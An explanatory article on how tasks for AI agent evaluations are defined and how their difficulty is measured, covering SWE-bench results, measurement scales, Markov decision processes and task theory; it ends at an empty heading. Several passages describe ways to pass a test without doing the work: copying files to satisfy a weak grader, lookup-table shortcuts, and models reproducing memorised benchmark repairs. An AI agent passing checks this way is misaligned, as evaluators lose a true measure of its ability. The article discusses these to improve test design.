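# Defining Tasks and Measuring Their Difficulty When Evaluating AI Agents

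## Why does an evaluation need a measure of difficulty?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps and chooses each step based on what it has seen so far. Most current agents consist of a language model and a program that lets the model run commands, edit files or browse the web. To evaluate an agent, people give it tasks with fixed rules for success and count how many it completes. This count depends on both the agent and the tasks, so a high count could mean that the agent is capable or that the tasks are easy. Evaluators try to separate these effects by measuring difficulty, which means giving each task a number that is higher for harder tasks. Researchers have proposed several such measures, including the time a skilled person would need and the amount of computation it takes to find a solution.

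### An example: repairing a bug

SWE-bench is a collection of real bug reports from twelve open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents one from SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra, in which the function kernS crashed on the input (2*x)/(x-1) because it used a variable before giving it a value. The agent receives the report and the code from before the repair, and must edit the code to fix the bug. The evaluators then run two sets of tests that the agent never sees. Tests in the first set fail on the broken code and pass once the bug is fixed. In this case, one of them calls kernS on the same input and checks the answer. Tests in the second set passed before the agent's edits and must still pass, to catch repairs that break something else.

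The scaffold is the program around the model. In the simple scaffold described in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the model reasons and issues a command or an edit. The scaffold carries it out and returns the output, with a note of how much text the model may still read and write. This repeats until the model submits its work or exceeds a limit. "Agent" means the model and scaffold together, because the same model can perform very differently in different scaffolds. OpenAI reports that on an easier subset of SWE-bench, GPT-4 solved 2.7 percent of the problems in an early scaffold and 28.3 percent in a later one. The choice of scaffold seems to matter less now. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) examined public results in which the same models had run in several scaffolds, and attributed 81 percent of the variation in ability to the model, 14 percent to the scaffold and 5 percent to the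 particular pairing. These estimates have wide margins of error because the comparison included only ten models and ten scaffolds.

An agent's policy is the procedure that determines its next action from what it has observed. After reading the crash report, one agent may search the code for the function's name, while another may run the failing input first. A trial is one attempt by an agent at one such repair. Language models generate text partly at random, so two trials by the same agent can end differently. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* therefore recommends running several. An agent that succeeds in 75 percent of its trials will pass three in a row about 42 percent of the time.

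The score is the evaluator's result for a trial, here 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. It need not match what the agent reports. In an example from Anthropic, a flight-booking agent says at the end that it has booked the flight, and the evaluator checks whether the database holds a reservation. A reward is a signal that the agent receives while it acts. The bug repair has no rewards, though a developer training the agent might give it a point for each test that starts to pass. Rewards need not add up to the score. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) gives the example of a maze, where a capable agent may go straight to the exit without any reward, while a sluggish one may need many encouraging signals and still never get out.

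The kernS repair is one instance, a concrete case with everything in it fixed. Benchmark builders usually call an instance a task, but in Hernández-Orallo's theory a task is the source of instances. This difference affects what difficulty can mean.

### The same agent at 78 percent and at 42

Suppose an agent repairs 90 percent of easy bugs and 30 percent of hard ones. On a test that is 80 percent easy, it scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78 percent. On a test that is 80 percent hard, it scores 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 30 = 42 percent. The agent is the same, but someone who saw only the two totals might think they came from two agents, one nearly twice as good as the other.

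The mix can also decide which of two agents comes out ahead. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench instances that software developers checked for fairness, and the developers also estimated how long each repair would take a person. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) splits the results of 88 agents by those estimates. Two of them, both in the same scaffold, look like this:

| Estimated repair time | Bugs | Inkling Small | Claude Sonnet 5 |
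|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 94% | 84% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 80% | 77% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 43% | 76% |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 33% | 67% |
| All | 500 | 82.2% | 79.6% |

Inkling Small wins overall because nine in ten bugs are quick to fix. If the three longest bugs were excluded and the two shorter bands stayed in their present proportion to each other, Claude Sonnet 5 would lead once the one-to-four-hour bugs made up more than about 15 percent of the test, instead of 8 percent. Chance may have widened the gap, because the long band is small and this is a striking pair among many. Still, a buyer with mostly long repairs to do would be unwise to rely on the overall score in the bottom row.

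Difficulty labels can also help explain why a score rose. With its best scaffold, GPT-4o solved 16 percent of the original SWE-bench and 33.2 percent of SWE-bench Verified. The Verified set contained a larger share of quick repairs, which would raise the score by itself. It also left out instances with vague reports or unfair tests, which no agent could reasonably have solved. OpenAI compared success rates on the two sets within each band of estimated repair time. A larger share of quick repairs would not have changed the rates within each band, but they rose, most clearly in the two easiest bands, which had the most instances. Removing the unfair instances therefore accounts for at least part of the increase.

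### What a difficulty scale is for

People often want to compare agents that have taken different tests. In *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*, Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2016) reject the idea of one standard battery for every system. Such a battery would have to suit all systems and distinguish any two of them, and it would soon go out of date and favour systems built to pass it. They propose instead to relate tasks to one another on their main dimensions, so that results from different tasks can be compared. The same problem arises on a smaller scale within a single benchmark. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified instances because 16 do not run reliably on its computers, while OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5 and Anthropic 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. How much such omissions matter depends on how hard the missing instances are. Epoch AI calculates that its omissions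 could distort a score by at most 3.2 percentage points, if an agent solved every other instance and none of the 16. It expects a much smaller distortion, because earlier agents had solved 11 of the 16 at least once.

Forecasting an agent's success also requires a measure of difficulty. A success rate of 78 percent on last month's bugs predicts next month's success only if the mix of bugs stays the same. With a difficulty estimate for each bug, one can forecast success on each bug separately. Bulut estimated difficulties from some agents' records and applied them to other agents. When one of these other agents repaired one bug and failed to repair another, the repaired bug had the lower estimated difficulty about 92 percent of the time. However, all of these bugs had already been attempted by the agents used for the estimates. Forecasting success on a bug that no agent has attempted requires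 knowing what makes bugs hard, and *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) points out that an overall solve rate doesn't explain this.

A third use of a difficulty measure is to save money. At the $1.29 per bug that Vals AI lists for Claude Opus 5, a full run of 500 costs about $645. Much of that is spent on bugs whose result was never in doubt. An adaptive test avoids them. After each trial, the evaluator updates an estimate of the agent's ability, then picks the unused bug whose difficulty is closest to that estimate. The agent is about equally likely to succeed or fail on that bug, so the result is the most informative. When Bulut simulated this test on existing records, 25 bugs gave ability estimates that correlated 0.98 with those from all 500. The success rate predicted from those 25 missed the true rate by 3.2 percentage points on average, compared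 with 7.0 for the raw success rate on 25 randomly chosen bugs.

Finally, a scale helps evaluators notice when a test has become too easy. Anthropic observes that when scores are near the top of a test, only the hardest instances remain unsolved, so a large gain in capability produces a small gain in score. SWE-bench Verified has reached that point. In September 2026 Claude Opus 5 solved 97 percent of it, and Vals AI no longer runs it on new models. For some of the best agents, bugs in the longer repair-time bands are no longer harder to fix. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 solved all 42 of the one-to-four-hour repairs and 95 percent of those in the band below.

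Agents can fail an instance that isn't hard in any useful sense, so the instances that remain unsolved should be interpreted with care. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 instances that one of its models had failed to solve consistently. Reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, or about 82. Some tests required a function name that the bug report never mentioned. Yet an agent that solves 97 percent of SWE-bench Verified fails only 15 instances, so it must have passed at least 67 of the flawed ones. Lucky guesses may explain a few of these passes, but for many it is more likely that the model had seen the published repairs in its training data. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the repairs, or details of the bug reports, from memory. OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench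 Pro as a successor, but it has proved little better. Its pass rates rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of its instances are broken, some because the tests are too strict and others because they accept incomplete repairs.

### Harder, harder by as much, twice as hard

Not every difficulty scale supports arithmetic. The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the standard classification of scales in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). He defined measurement broadly, as assigning numerals to things according to rules, and sorted scales by how far one can change the numerals without losing information. The weakest kind, the nominal scale, uses numbers only as names, like those on football shirts. A measure of difficulty needs at least the next kind, the ordinal scale, which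 ranks things.

An ordinal scale shows only the order of items. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness is the usual example, and the four repair-time bands form another if they are numbered 1 to 4. Such a scale can show that one bug is harder than another, but the numbers 1, 2, 10 and 50 would show this as well as 1, 2, 3 and 4. Comparisons of averages can therefore depend on which numbers are chosen. Suppose one test has two bugs from band 2, and another has one bug from band 1 and one from band 3. If the bands are numbered 1 to 4, both tests have an average difficulty of 2. If they are numbered 1, 2, 10 and 50, the averages are 2 and 5.5. Stevens thought averaging ranks often led to useful results and did not want to forbid it, but he advised caution about the conclusions.

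On an interval scale, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere. Suppose every agent's odds of repairing bug B (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are half its odds of repairing bug A, and its odds of repairing bug C are half its odds for B. Then C is harder than B by as much as B is harder than A, and we can record this by giving A, B and C difficulties of 0, 1 and 2. The numbers 10, 11 and 12 would work equally well because the zero is arbitrary, so we cannot say that C is "twice as hard" as B. Temperature in Celsius works the same way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out that an object at 60 degrees is not twice as hot as one at 30.

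Saying that one task is "twice as hard" as another requires a ratio scale, which has a true zero, as length, duration and temperature in kelvins do. We can change only the unit of such a scale, and this leaves ratios the same, so a two-hour repair takes twice as long as a one-hour repair whether we measure in hours or seconds. If difficulty is defined as repair time, the two-hour repair is also twice as hard. But doubling the time a person needs may not have a fixed effect on an agent's chances of success, and only evidence from agents can show whether it does.

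### The Markov decision process

Some measures of difficulty rest on estimates and records like those above. Others start from a mathematical description of the agent's task, most commonly a Markov decision process (MDP). Hernández-Orallo says MDPs have been especially useful for formalising learning tasks, but thinks they fit some tasks badly.

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, and a reward for each step. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The agent and the environment take turns. "Markov" means that the chances of the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on what happened earlier.

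A robot on a three-by-three grid starts at the bottom left and must reach the exit at the top right. The state is the cell it occupies, and the actions are up, down, left and right. Each move succeeds with probability 0.8; otherwise the robot stays where it is, as it does when it drives into a wall. The robot loses 1 point for each attempted move and gains 10 for reaching the exit. A policy here is a rule that picks an action for each cell, such as "go up until the top row, then go right". This policy requires four successful moves, each of which takes 1.25 attempts on average, so its average score is 10 − (4 × 1.25) = 5 points. No policy has a higher average score, because no route is shorter.

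In a partially observed MDP, or POMDP, the agent receives an observation instead of seeing the state. The model therefore has two further parts: a set of possible observations and the probability of each one given the state and the last action. Suppose the robot now starts in an unknown cell, with every cell equally likely, and its sensor gives only the number of walls its cell touches. A corner gives 2, the middle of a side gives 1 and the centre gives 0. If the first reading is 1, the robot is in the middle of one of the four sides, each with probability 0.25. It tries to go up, and the sensor gives 1 again. If the robot was in the middle of the top side, this reading was certain because the wall stopped the move. From the other three positions, it happens only when the move fails, with probability 0.2. The probability that the robot is at the top therefore rises to 0.25 / (0.25 + 3 × 0.05)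 = 62.5 percent, and the probability of each other position falls to 12.5 percent. The last reading alone would not have given these figures, so a good policy in a POMDP generally has to use the history of actions and observations.

The bug repair has this second form. The state is everything on the agent's computer, including files it has not opened. An action is a command or an edit, and the observation is the resulting screen output. The agent knows from the crash report that kernS fails on one input, but it must run more commands to find the faulty line.

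## What counts as a task?

A Markov decision process for the kernS repair describes one computer with one bug. It doesn't specify which other bugs the evaluator should use, whether the agent may practise first, or which repairs count as correct. Changing any of these choices can make the test easier or harder without changing the bug.

### The case for a theory of tasks

Thórisson and colleagues contrast AI with aeronautics. Engineers designing an aircraft to carry 300 passengers across the Atlantic within eight hours can work out preliminary requirements from physics. They can then simulate the design with stronger wind or a steeper descent and understand how each change affects the aircraft. AI evaluators have no comparable theory. When an agent does worse on a new benchmark than on an old one, they can't trace the drop to particular differences between the two.

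Thórisson and colleagues propose a theory about pairs of a task and an environment. The environment contains the relevant objects and the rules by which they interact, and the task specifies which states the agent should bring about or avoid. *Towards a Theory of Causally Grounded Tasks*, Belenchia's master's thesis from the same group, illustrates why the two belong together. Washing dishes in a kitchen and washing them in a spacecraft without gravity have the same goal but call for very different actions.

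A theory of tasks should provide measures of properties such as determinism, ergodicity, continuity, asynchronicity, dynamism, observability, controllability, periodicity and repeatability. Ergodicity here means roughly how far the agent can undo its mistakes. A programmer can reverse a bad edit, for example, but usually can't recall an email. Dynamism concerns change that the agent doesn't cause. When an agent repairs a bug, the code stays the same until the agent edits it, while traffic keeps moving whatever a driver does. Evaluators could use such measures to compare tasks, estimate the time and energy each one requires, split tasks into parts and build new ones to specification.

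Thórisson and colleagues hold that every realistic task should have a deadline and an energy budget, because leaving them out means assuming that time and energy are unlimited. In the worked example, a car on a frictionless surface has 5 seconds and 10 joules of fuel to reach a target 8 metres away. The agent observes the car's position and sets the power, up to 10 joules per second. At full power, the fuel runs out after one second and the car coasts past the target at 2.863 seconds. At 0.15 joules per second, the car uses 1.48 joules but takes 9.865 seconds and misses the deadline.

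In the same year, *FraMoTEC* (Thorarensen, Thórisson and colleagues) presented software for assembling simulated tasks of this kind from objects, motors, sensors and goals. *SAGE* (Eberding, Thórisson and colleagues, 2020) presented a platform for testing a broader range of learning systems. The theory has advanced more slowly than the software. Thorarensen and colleagues could not yet predict how an extra goal would change the minimum time and energy a task requires, and about five years later Belenchia wrote that no comprehensive theory existed. In the thesis, Belenchia proposes counting the causal relationships that an agent must understand to reach the goal, and calls this quantity intricacy. *About the Intricacy of Tasks* (Eberding, Belenchia and colleagues, 2022) returned to the idea. Belenchia's main example is a pole balanced on a moving cart, which a few equations describe fully.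 Counting the causal relationships in a large Python project would be far harder.

### Why one question is not enough

Suppose an evaluator tests whether an agent can divide by asking only for 1252/626. The policy "answer 2" gets full marks without dividing anything. It would also get full marks if the only question were 6/3, which most people would find easier. Hernández-Orallo uses this example to argue that even the difficulty of a single instance has meaning only relative to a task with many instances.

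If the evaluator adds a second question, 1252/313, then always answering 2 fails, but a table with two answers still works. With a thousand questions, the table needs a thousand entries, and a general method of division is probably shorter. If the evaluator draws both numbers at random from a large enough range, no table of practical size will work.

The instances also have to vary in ways that prevent success by shortcuts. In a test that psychologists have given to dolphins, sea lions and many other animals, the subject sees two panels of dots and must choose one by the number of dots. In Hernández-Orallo's version, each panel has between 1 and 16 dots and the correct choice is the panel with fewer. The dots differ in size, so the panel with fewer dots isn't always the lighter one. There are far too many possible panels to memorise. Yet a program that cannot count is right 86.75 percent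 of the time, above the 80 percent that many animal studies treat as success. It checks 100 random points on each panel and chooses the panel where fewer points are dark. To test counting, an evaluator would need more pairs in which the panel with fewer dots is at least as dark as the other.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 fixed instances, so a lookup table of 500 repairs would solve it, and a model that has memorised some of the published repairs already has part of that table. Thorarensen and colleagues' software generates new variants from ranges that the evaluator sets for starting values and goals. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026) suggests another way to get variety. Bercovich, who reviews submissions to Terminal Bench, a collection of tasks that agents carry out on a computer's command line, prefers tasks that require a program to those that require an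 answer. If the agent must write a division program, the evaluator can run it on a hundred pairs of numbers that the agent has never seen. The agent might still have memorised the program, but it would then have memorised a general method for division rather than a list of answers.

### Having a skill and acquiring one

Many animals choose the larger of two amounts of food without any training. Researchers rewarded Talon, a bottlenose dolphin, for choosing the smaller amount instead. Tests like this usually begin with training trials that don't count toward the score. A good score without training shows that the animal already had the skill, while a good score after training shows that it could learn it. Hernández-Orallo warns that people easily confuse having a skill with being able to learn it, because evaluators measure performance the same way for both.

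What an AI agent needs to succeed at a task often depends on whether the evaluator erases its memory between trials. In one of Hernández-Orallo's examples, the agent must produce the same long text in every trial and sees the correct text afterwards. An agent that keeps its memory can fail the first trial and then copy the text it saw, but one whose memory is erased must already contain the text or some way of producing it.

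The number of trials matters too. Suppose agent A succeeds 70 percent of the time, however often it tries. Agent B starts at 20 percent and improves by 10 percentage points with each trial until it reaches 90. If the evaluator erases B's memory after every trial, B scores 20 percent. If B keeps its memory, it scores lower than A over ten trials, averaging 62 percent, but higher than A over twenty, averaging 76 percent.

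Thorarensen and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on a simulated plotter. Each agent had to move an object to the right position and then switch on the plotter, within limits on time and energy. One agent learned by trial and error and had practised on easier versions. The other followed a short program the researchers had written for this task. Over 200 attempts, the programmed agent did much better and more consistently but never improved.

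Some features make a skill harder to learn without making it harder to use. Belenchia describes a lamp that lights when three switches are in the correct combination, which takes at most eight tries to find. If 997 switches that don't affect the lamp are added, someone who knows the three working switches can ignore the rest, but a newcomer has to find out which ones matter. Setting all thousand at random would still light the lamp about once in eight tries, but it wouldn't show which three switches were responsible.

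### Three views of complexity

*A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity* (Chen, Paas and Sweller, 2023) summarises a 2012 review in which Liu and Li collected 24 definitions of task complexity. Eighteen describe features of the task, such as the number of goals or steps. Two describe resources the performer needs, such as knowledge. Three describe an interaction between task and performer, such as familiarity, and uncertainty counts as both a feature and an interaction. In the kernS repair, the number of lines to change is a feature of the task, the computation needed to find them is a resource, and whether the agent has seen SymPy's code before is part of the interaction.

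Features are the easiest to measure because an evaluator can count them without watching anyone attempt the task, but the counts can mislead. When Thorarensen and colleagues doubled the number of objects an agent had to move into place, from 10 to 20, the time and energy it used rose but did not double. Chen and colleagues object that such counts also ignore what the performer knows. By their count, a beginner solving 3x = 9 has to deal with 15 symbols at once, while someone who knows algebra recalls the method and has much less to keep in mind. Counts can also miss steps that people hardly notice but that are hard for an AI agent. Few programmers would think of using nano, a simple text editor, as a step in a task, but Bercovich describes GPT-5 getting stuck because it opened nano and couldn't operate it.

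Measuring the resources a task requires comes closer to what evaluators want to know, but they have to decide whose resources to measure. Ranking tasks by a person's working time can produce a different order than ranking them by a computer's processing steps. Hernández-Orallo defines difficulty by the number of computing steps needed to find a good policy.

Some researchers use "difficulty" only for the interaction between a task and the agent attempting it. *Beyond Psychometrics*, a 2017 psychology paper, attributes complexity to the demands of the task and the situation, and uses difficulty for how well people cope with those demands. Belenchia likewise treats intricacy as a property of the task, and difficulty as dependent on both the task and the agent. Under these definitions, a task has a different difficulty for each agent. Giving it a single difficulty score requires choosing a reference,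 such as a skilled programmer or the average result of a group of agents.

### The same instruction, a different task

Besides its instruction, a benchmark task includes the agent's tools, the limits on time and money, and the grader, which is the procedure that turns the outcome of a trial into a score. A task that Bercovich wrote for Terminal Bench has a short instruction to install Windows XP on a simulated computer and leave it running at the login screen. The agent has the installation disc as a file, the program that simulates the computer, and two hours. The grader searches the simulated computer's disk for 12 Windows files, compares a screenshot with pictures of the login screen, and looks for evidence of the required user account.

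If the grader searched only for the 12 files, an agent could pass by copying them onto the disk without installing Windows. The instruction would be the same, but the task would be to copy files, which is much easier.

Changing the grader can also make a task harder. Bercovich reviewed a task in which the agent had to set permissions so that only certain people could do certain things. One group of tests checked what each person could do, and another inspected the permission settings directly. Suppose a user, Ana, must be able to edit a file. One agent makes Ana the file's owner, and another adds her to a group with editing rights. Both pass a test that logs in as Ana and edits the file. If another test checks that Ana owns the file, the second agent fails, even though it did what the instruction asked.

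The time limit has a similar effect. In the driving example, a car that keeps its power constant needs 144/t³ joules per second to arrive in t seconds. That is 0.144 joules per second for a 10-second deadline and 1.152, eight times as much, for a 5-second deadline. The policy "drive at 0.15 joules per second" therefore meets the first deadline but not the second. In the Windows XP example, installation alone takes 30 to 60 minutes, so no agent could succeed within 20 minutes.

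Changing the time limit can also reverse a ranking. Suppose agent A repairs 60 percent of bugs, all within ten minutes, and agent B repairs 80 percent but needs half an hour for half of those. A leads 60 to 40 under a ten-minute limit but trails 60 to 80 under a half-hour limit. Spending caps can have the same effect. Claude Opus 5's trials on SWE-bench Verified cost more than a dollar on average, so a one-dollar cap would cut at least some of them short.

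Even the wording of a problem can influence how people approach it. *Beyond Psychometrics* describes an experiment in which people explored a system to find out how its variables affected one another. When the researchers changed only the names of the variables, people explored the system differently.

Evaluators also have to decide what belongs to the task and what belongs to the agent. Thórisson and colleagues count the agent's body, meaning its sensors and motors, as part of the environment, so that a test measures only the controller. A scaffold is something like a body for a language model. GPT-4's very different scores in two scaffolds are results on two different tasks if the scaffold is part of the environment, but results of two different agents on the same task if it is part of the agent. Either choice can work, but an evaluator who switches between them may mistake a better scaffold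 for a better model.

### Should the environment be difficult?

Bercovich argues that the difficulty of a benchmark task should come from the problem and not from the environment. An agent shouldn't fail because the time limit is too short, the computer has too little memory, or the grader rejects an amount with a dollar sign. Bercovich thinks such failures reveal little about whether the agent can find an approach and correct its own mistakes. They can also be hard to reproduce, because when memory is deliberately scarce, an agent may pass on one machine and fail on an almost identical one. Bercovich also sees no value in making a task longer with more of the same work, since thirty minutes of working through a problem are more informative than thirty minutes of waiting for a program to compile.

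Bercovich bases this advice on experience as a reviewer, not on an experiment, and the Windows XP task fits it badly. Much of that task's difficulty comes from its environment. The agent has to run Windows on a simulated computer inside a Linux container (an isolated section of the host system) and suppress every dialogue box that would otherwise wait for a mouse click. Little of the task would remain without these obstacles, yet Bercovich considers it one of the best made for Terminal Bench. Bercovich also wants tasks to be authentic engineering problems, and engineers often have to work with old software and computers they can't reconfigure.

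The claim is more convincing if it is taken to distinguish obstacles that belong to the job from obstacles the evaluator added. Anyone who installed Windows XP this way would have to deal with the dialogue boxes. A ten-minute limit on a repair that nobody needs before tomorrow is an obstacle the evaluator added, but the same limit may be realistic when a payment system has failed and customers are waiting. Bercovich recommends checking whether a task is hard or merely unfair by reading the records of several failed trials and looking for what they have in common.

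Permissions are a less clear case. Bercovich prefers to give agents unrestricted access so that they don't waste time on permissions, which makes sense in a test of problem-solving. But a company might not give its agents administrator rights, and then working within the permissions is part of the job. Output formats raise the same issue. Bercovich agrees that models must get them right, but says that Terminal Bench is meant to measure a different capability. Evaluators who want to compare agents' reasoning have good reason to remove these obstacles, but a company choosing an agent for its own systems should keep them in its tests, even though realistic environments can be expensive to run. The Windows XP task was left out of the official Terminal Bench 1.0 collection because it took too long.

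## Which evaluation tasks fit badly into a Markov decision process?

Hernández-Orallo argues that Markov decision processes (MDPs) are a poor basis for defining several kinds of evaluation task, and for measuring how much computation an agent uses on them. In an MDP, the agent and the environment take turns, so nothing changes until the agent acts, and the agent must act at every step, even if its action is "do nothing". This is an awkward way to model a task like installing Windows XP, where the installer runs by itself and the agent has little to do for half an hour or more except check the screen now and then.

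### Four tasks that strain the model

In a response-time test, a signal appears after a random delay, and the subject must press the left or right button as the signal indicates. If the environment waited for the agent's move, an agent that took a minute to react would do as well as one that took a millisecond. Time can matter even in games with turns. A chess player can think during the opponent's turn, so a model of a timed match must track both players' thinking time.

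Translation fits badly into an MDP because texts have no fixed length, while the usual MDP has finite sets of states and actions. If the agent translates an English sentence into Spanish in one action, every possible Spanish sentence must be an action. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, there are 10²⁵⁰ strings of 50 words. The agent could instead write one word per action, which keeps the set of actions small. But the state must then include the English text and all the Spanish written so far, so the set of states becomes enormous.

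A maze task fits badly into an MDP when the evaluator uses rewards as hints, because an MDP judges a policy by the sum of its rewards, often with less weight on later ones. Suppose a robot gets a point whenever it moves closer to the exit. A robot that goes straight out of a small maze may collect 4 points, while one that keeps stepping forward and back collects 30 and never leaves. Giving a single point at the exit instead would correct the sum, but it would remove the hints that some robots need to find the way. Hernández-Orallo therefore lets each task define how the score depends on the rewards, if it does at all.

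When an agent has to wait, the number of computing steps it uses depends on how many turns there are per second. Suppose an agent waits 10 seconds for a signal, using 3 steps per turn to check for it, and then does a calculation of 5,000 steps. With 10 turns per second, it uses 300 steps on waiting and 5,300 in total. With 1,000 turns per second, the wait takes 10,000 turns and the total rises to 35,000, although the agent does no more useful work. The average also changes, falling from 53 steps per turn to 3.5. The maximum per turn stays at about 5,000, but it would be the same for an agent that repeated the whole calculation on every turn.

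The number of steps a wait is divided into can also change how hard it is. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a 20-step marshmallow test for language models. At each step, the agent must write either "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow". Eating ends the trial with 1 point, and waiting to the end earns 2. An agent with a 1 percent chance of giving in at each step would last all 20 steps 82 percent of the time, but only 13 percent of the time if the same wait were divided into 200 steps.

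### Machines that share a clock

Hernández-Orallo replaces the turn-taking model with two machines, one for the task and one for the agent. Each has a program, a finite memory and a source of random numbers, and both can read the same clock, which may show real or simulated time. The task needs random numbers to vary its instances, and an agent may need them to act unpredictably, as some prey animals do to escape a predator.

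The machines communicate through separate channels. The task sends observations to the agent, and the agent sends back actions. Either can send a message at any time, of any length that fits in memory. Another channel carries rewards, if the task has any, and another carries the agent's score when the trial ends. The score is a number from 0 to 1, and every trial has a time limit. Turn-taking is a special case in which the task's program waits for an action before sending the next observation.

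Both machines also have an instruction, sleep(t), that stops all computation until time t. In the response-time test, the task's machine picks a random delay, sleeps until it is over, sends "left" or "right", and records when the answer arrives. The agent's machine can sleep between checks for the signal. Only the steps a machine performs while awake count towards its total computation, so the amount of computation used in waiting no longer depends on how finely time is divided.

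Hernández-Orallo compares a policy that checks for the signal a million times per second with one that checks ten times per second and sleeps in between. Suppose the signal comes after 5 seconds, each check takes 3 steps, and recognising the signal and pressing the button takes 1,000. The fast policy uses about 15 million steps and the slow one 1,150. The fast policy checks 100,000 times as often but uses only about 13,000 times as many steps, because both policies spend the same 1,000 steps recognising the signal and pressing the button.

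The slow policy notices the signal a twentieth of a second late on average, and a tenth of a second late at most. Both policies can succeed every time if the evaluator accepts any answer within a fifth of a second, but if the limit is a twentieth of a second, the slow policy misses it about half the time.

This trade-off depends partly on which instructions the machine has. An ordinary computer can put a program to sleep until a given time or until an input arrives. A policy that could sleep until an input arrived could react at once with hardly any checking, so responding quickly would take almost no extra computation.

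Tasks without turns are common outside the laboratory. Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, point out that a voice assistant has to listen while it thinks, and that an agent monitoring a computer has to notice new faults while it deals with an old one. Most language-model agents instead read, think, act and then read again. Yakushev and colleagues built software that runs several copies of a model at once and lets them see one another's work as it appears. One copy can reason about a problem while another reports progress to the user. Without special training, Qwen models could follow live video, play video games and monitor a system in this way. They could also set up their own parallel processes, but not yet reliably.

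### Putting time into the state

The best reply to Hernández-Orallo is that an MDP's state can contain anything, including the time, the action under way and everything that has happened so far. Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this works when the agent has exactly one time step to choose each action. Suppose a robot is moving right while its program works out the next move. Predicting the robot's next cell requires knowing both its present cell and the move under way. If the state consists of both, the result is an ordinary turn-taking MDP that produces the same states and rewards as the real-time process.

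Ramstedt and Pal also prove a converse, that a turn-taking game can be part of a real-time process if the state records whose turn it is. In this sense neither model can describe more than the other. But when they trained a standard learning algorithm on both versions of several control tasks, it did worse on the real-time version. They had expected this, because the algorithm had to learn from experience that its actions take effect one step late.

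The state grows more complicated if the agent can decide how long to think. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish et al., 2026) studies this in games including a real-time version of Pac-Man, where the ghosts keep moving while the agent plans. At each decision, the agent chooses to plan for one, two, three or four frames, and a quick reflex policy steers until the plan is ready. An ordinary state would have to record how long the agent had chosen to plan and how much of that planning was done.

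Muppidi and colleagues use a semi-Markov decision process instead. This is an MDP in which the time between decisions can vary, so "plan for four frames" becomes a single decision that lasts four frames. Their agent learned to react quickly when a ghost was close and to plan for longer when the ghosts were far away. It averaged 2,370 points, about 10 percent more than the 2,149 scored by the best agent that always planned for the same length of time. In Tetris the gain was 65 percent, from 27.6 to 45.6.

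Semi-Markov models still have trouble when several processes run at once. Simmons and Younes, in *A Formalism for Stochastic Decision Processes with Asynchronous Events*, give the example of two machines that crash at times 2.5 and 3.1. A semi-Markov model restarts its clock at every change of state, so after the first crash it has no record that the other machine has been running for 2.5 units of time. This matters if a machine is more likely to crash the longer it has run. A generalised semi-Markov decision process solves this by keeping a separate clock for each event that may still happen.

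*Solving generalized semi-Markov decision processes using continuous phase-type distributions* (Younes and Simmons, 2004) shows how to approximate any such process with an ordinary MDP by dividing each wait into phases and adding the current phase to the state. The generalised model's separate clocks can justify their extra complexity. *GSMDPs for Multi-Robot Sequential Decision-Making* reports that models with fixed time steps can force robots to stand idle between actions when they should be reacting to sudden changes. The generalised model gave better solutions than fixed time steps, both in simulation and on a team of real robots.

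### Putting history into the state

Developers of language-model agents often include the history in the state. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a paper on training software agents, defines the state as the prompt plus every tool call and its output so far. The agent gets a single score at the end. With this definition, the next state depends only on the present state and action, because the present state contains the past. The same method would work for a translation that the agent writes word by word.

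The drawback of treating an agent's whole history as its state is that no state occurs twice in a trial. A robot on a grid can return to a cell and use what it learned there. To learn anything general, an agent whose state is its whole history has to work out which parts of that history matter, and the MDP doesn't identify them.

Real agents also can't keep their whole history in view. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report on a family of language models, defines the state as the text in the model's context window, which is all the model can read at that moment. It counts the scaffold as part of the environment, and the scaffold may shorten or rearrange this text. Suppose an agent has edited the kernS function and the scaffold has since deleted the record of that edit. Whether the tests pass now depends on an edit that the text doesn't show, so the text is no longer a Markov state, although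 it may be close enough to one for training.

### What is still missing

Most of Hernández-Orallo's examples are tasks that an MDP can represent, though inconveniently. Delays, clocks and histories can all go into the state. Texts of unlimited length require infinitely many states, but an MDP can have infinitely many states, and any real trial has a limited length. Hernández-Orallo concedes that modified MDPs could cover all these cases, and that an agent can still use an MDP to solve a task that the evaluator has defined another way.

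The objection about the amount of computation is harder to answer. An MDP policy specifies only what to do in each state, so two programs that always choose the same actions are the same policy, even if one uses a thousand times as many computing steps to choose them. Adding the time to the state shows when an action arrives, but not how much computation went into it, since a program may have been idle for most of that time.

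An evaluator can add computation to the model, as Muppidi and colleagues did, but has to make assumptions about the agent's machine. They fixed the planning program and assumed that it could run 32 simulations of the game per frame. Hernández-Orallo also has to choose a machine with a particular set of instructions. Anyone who measures difficulty in computing steps has to make a similar choice, but an evaluator who only checks whether an agent pressed the right button in time does not.

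### Tasks that no reward can describe

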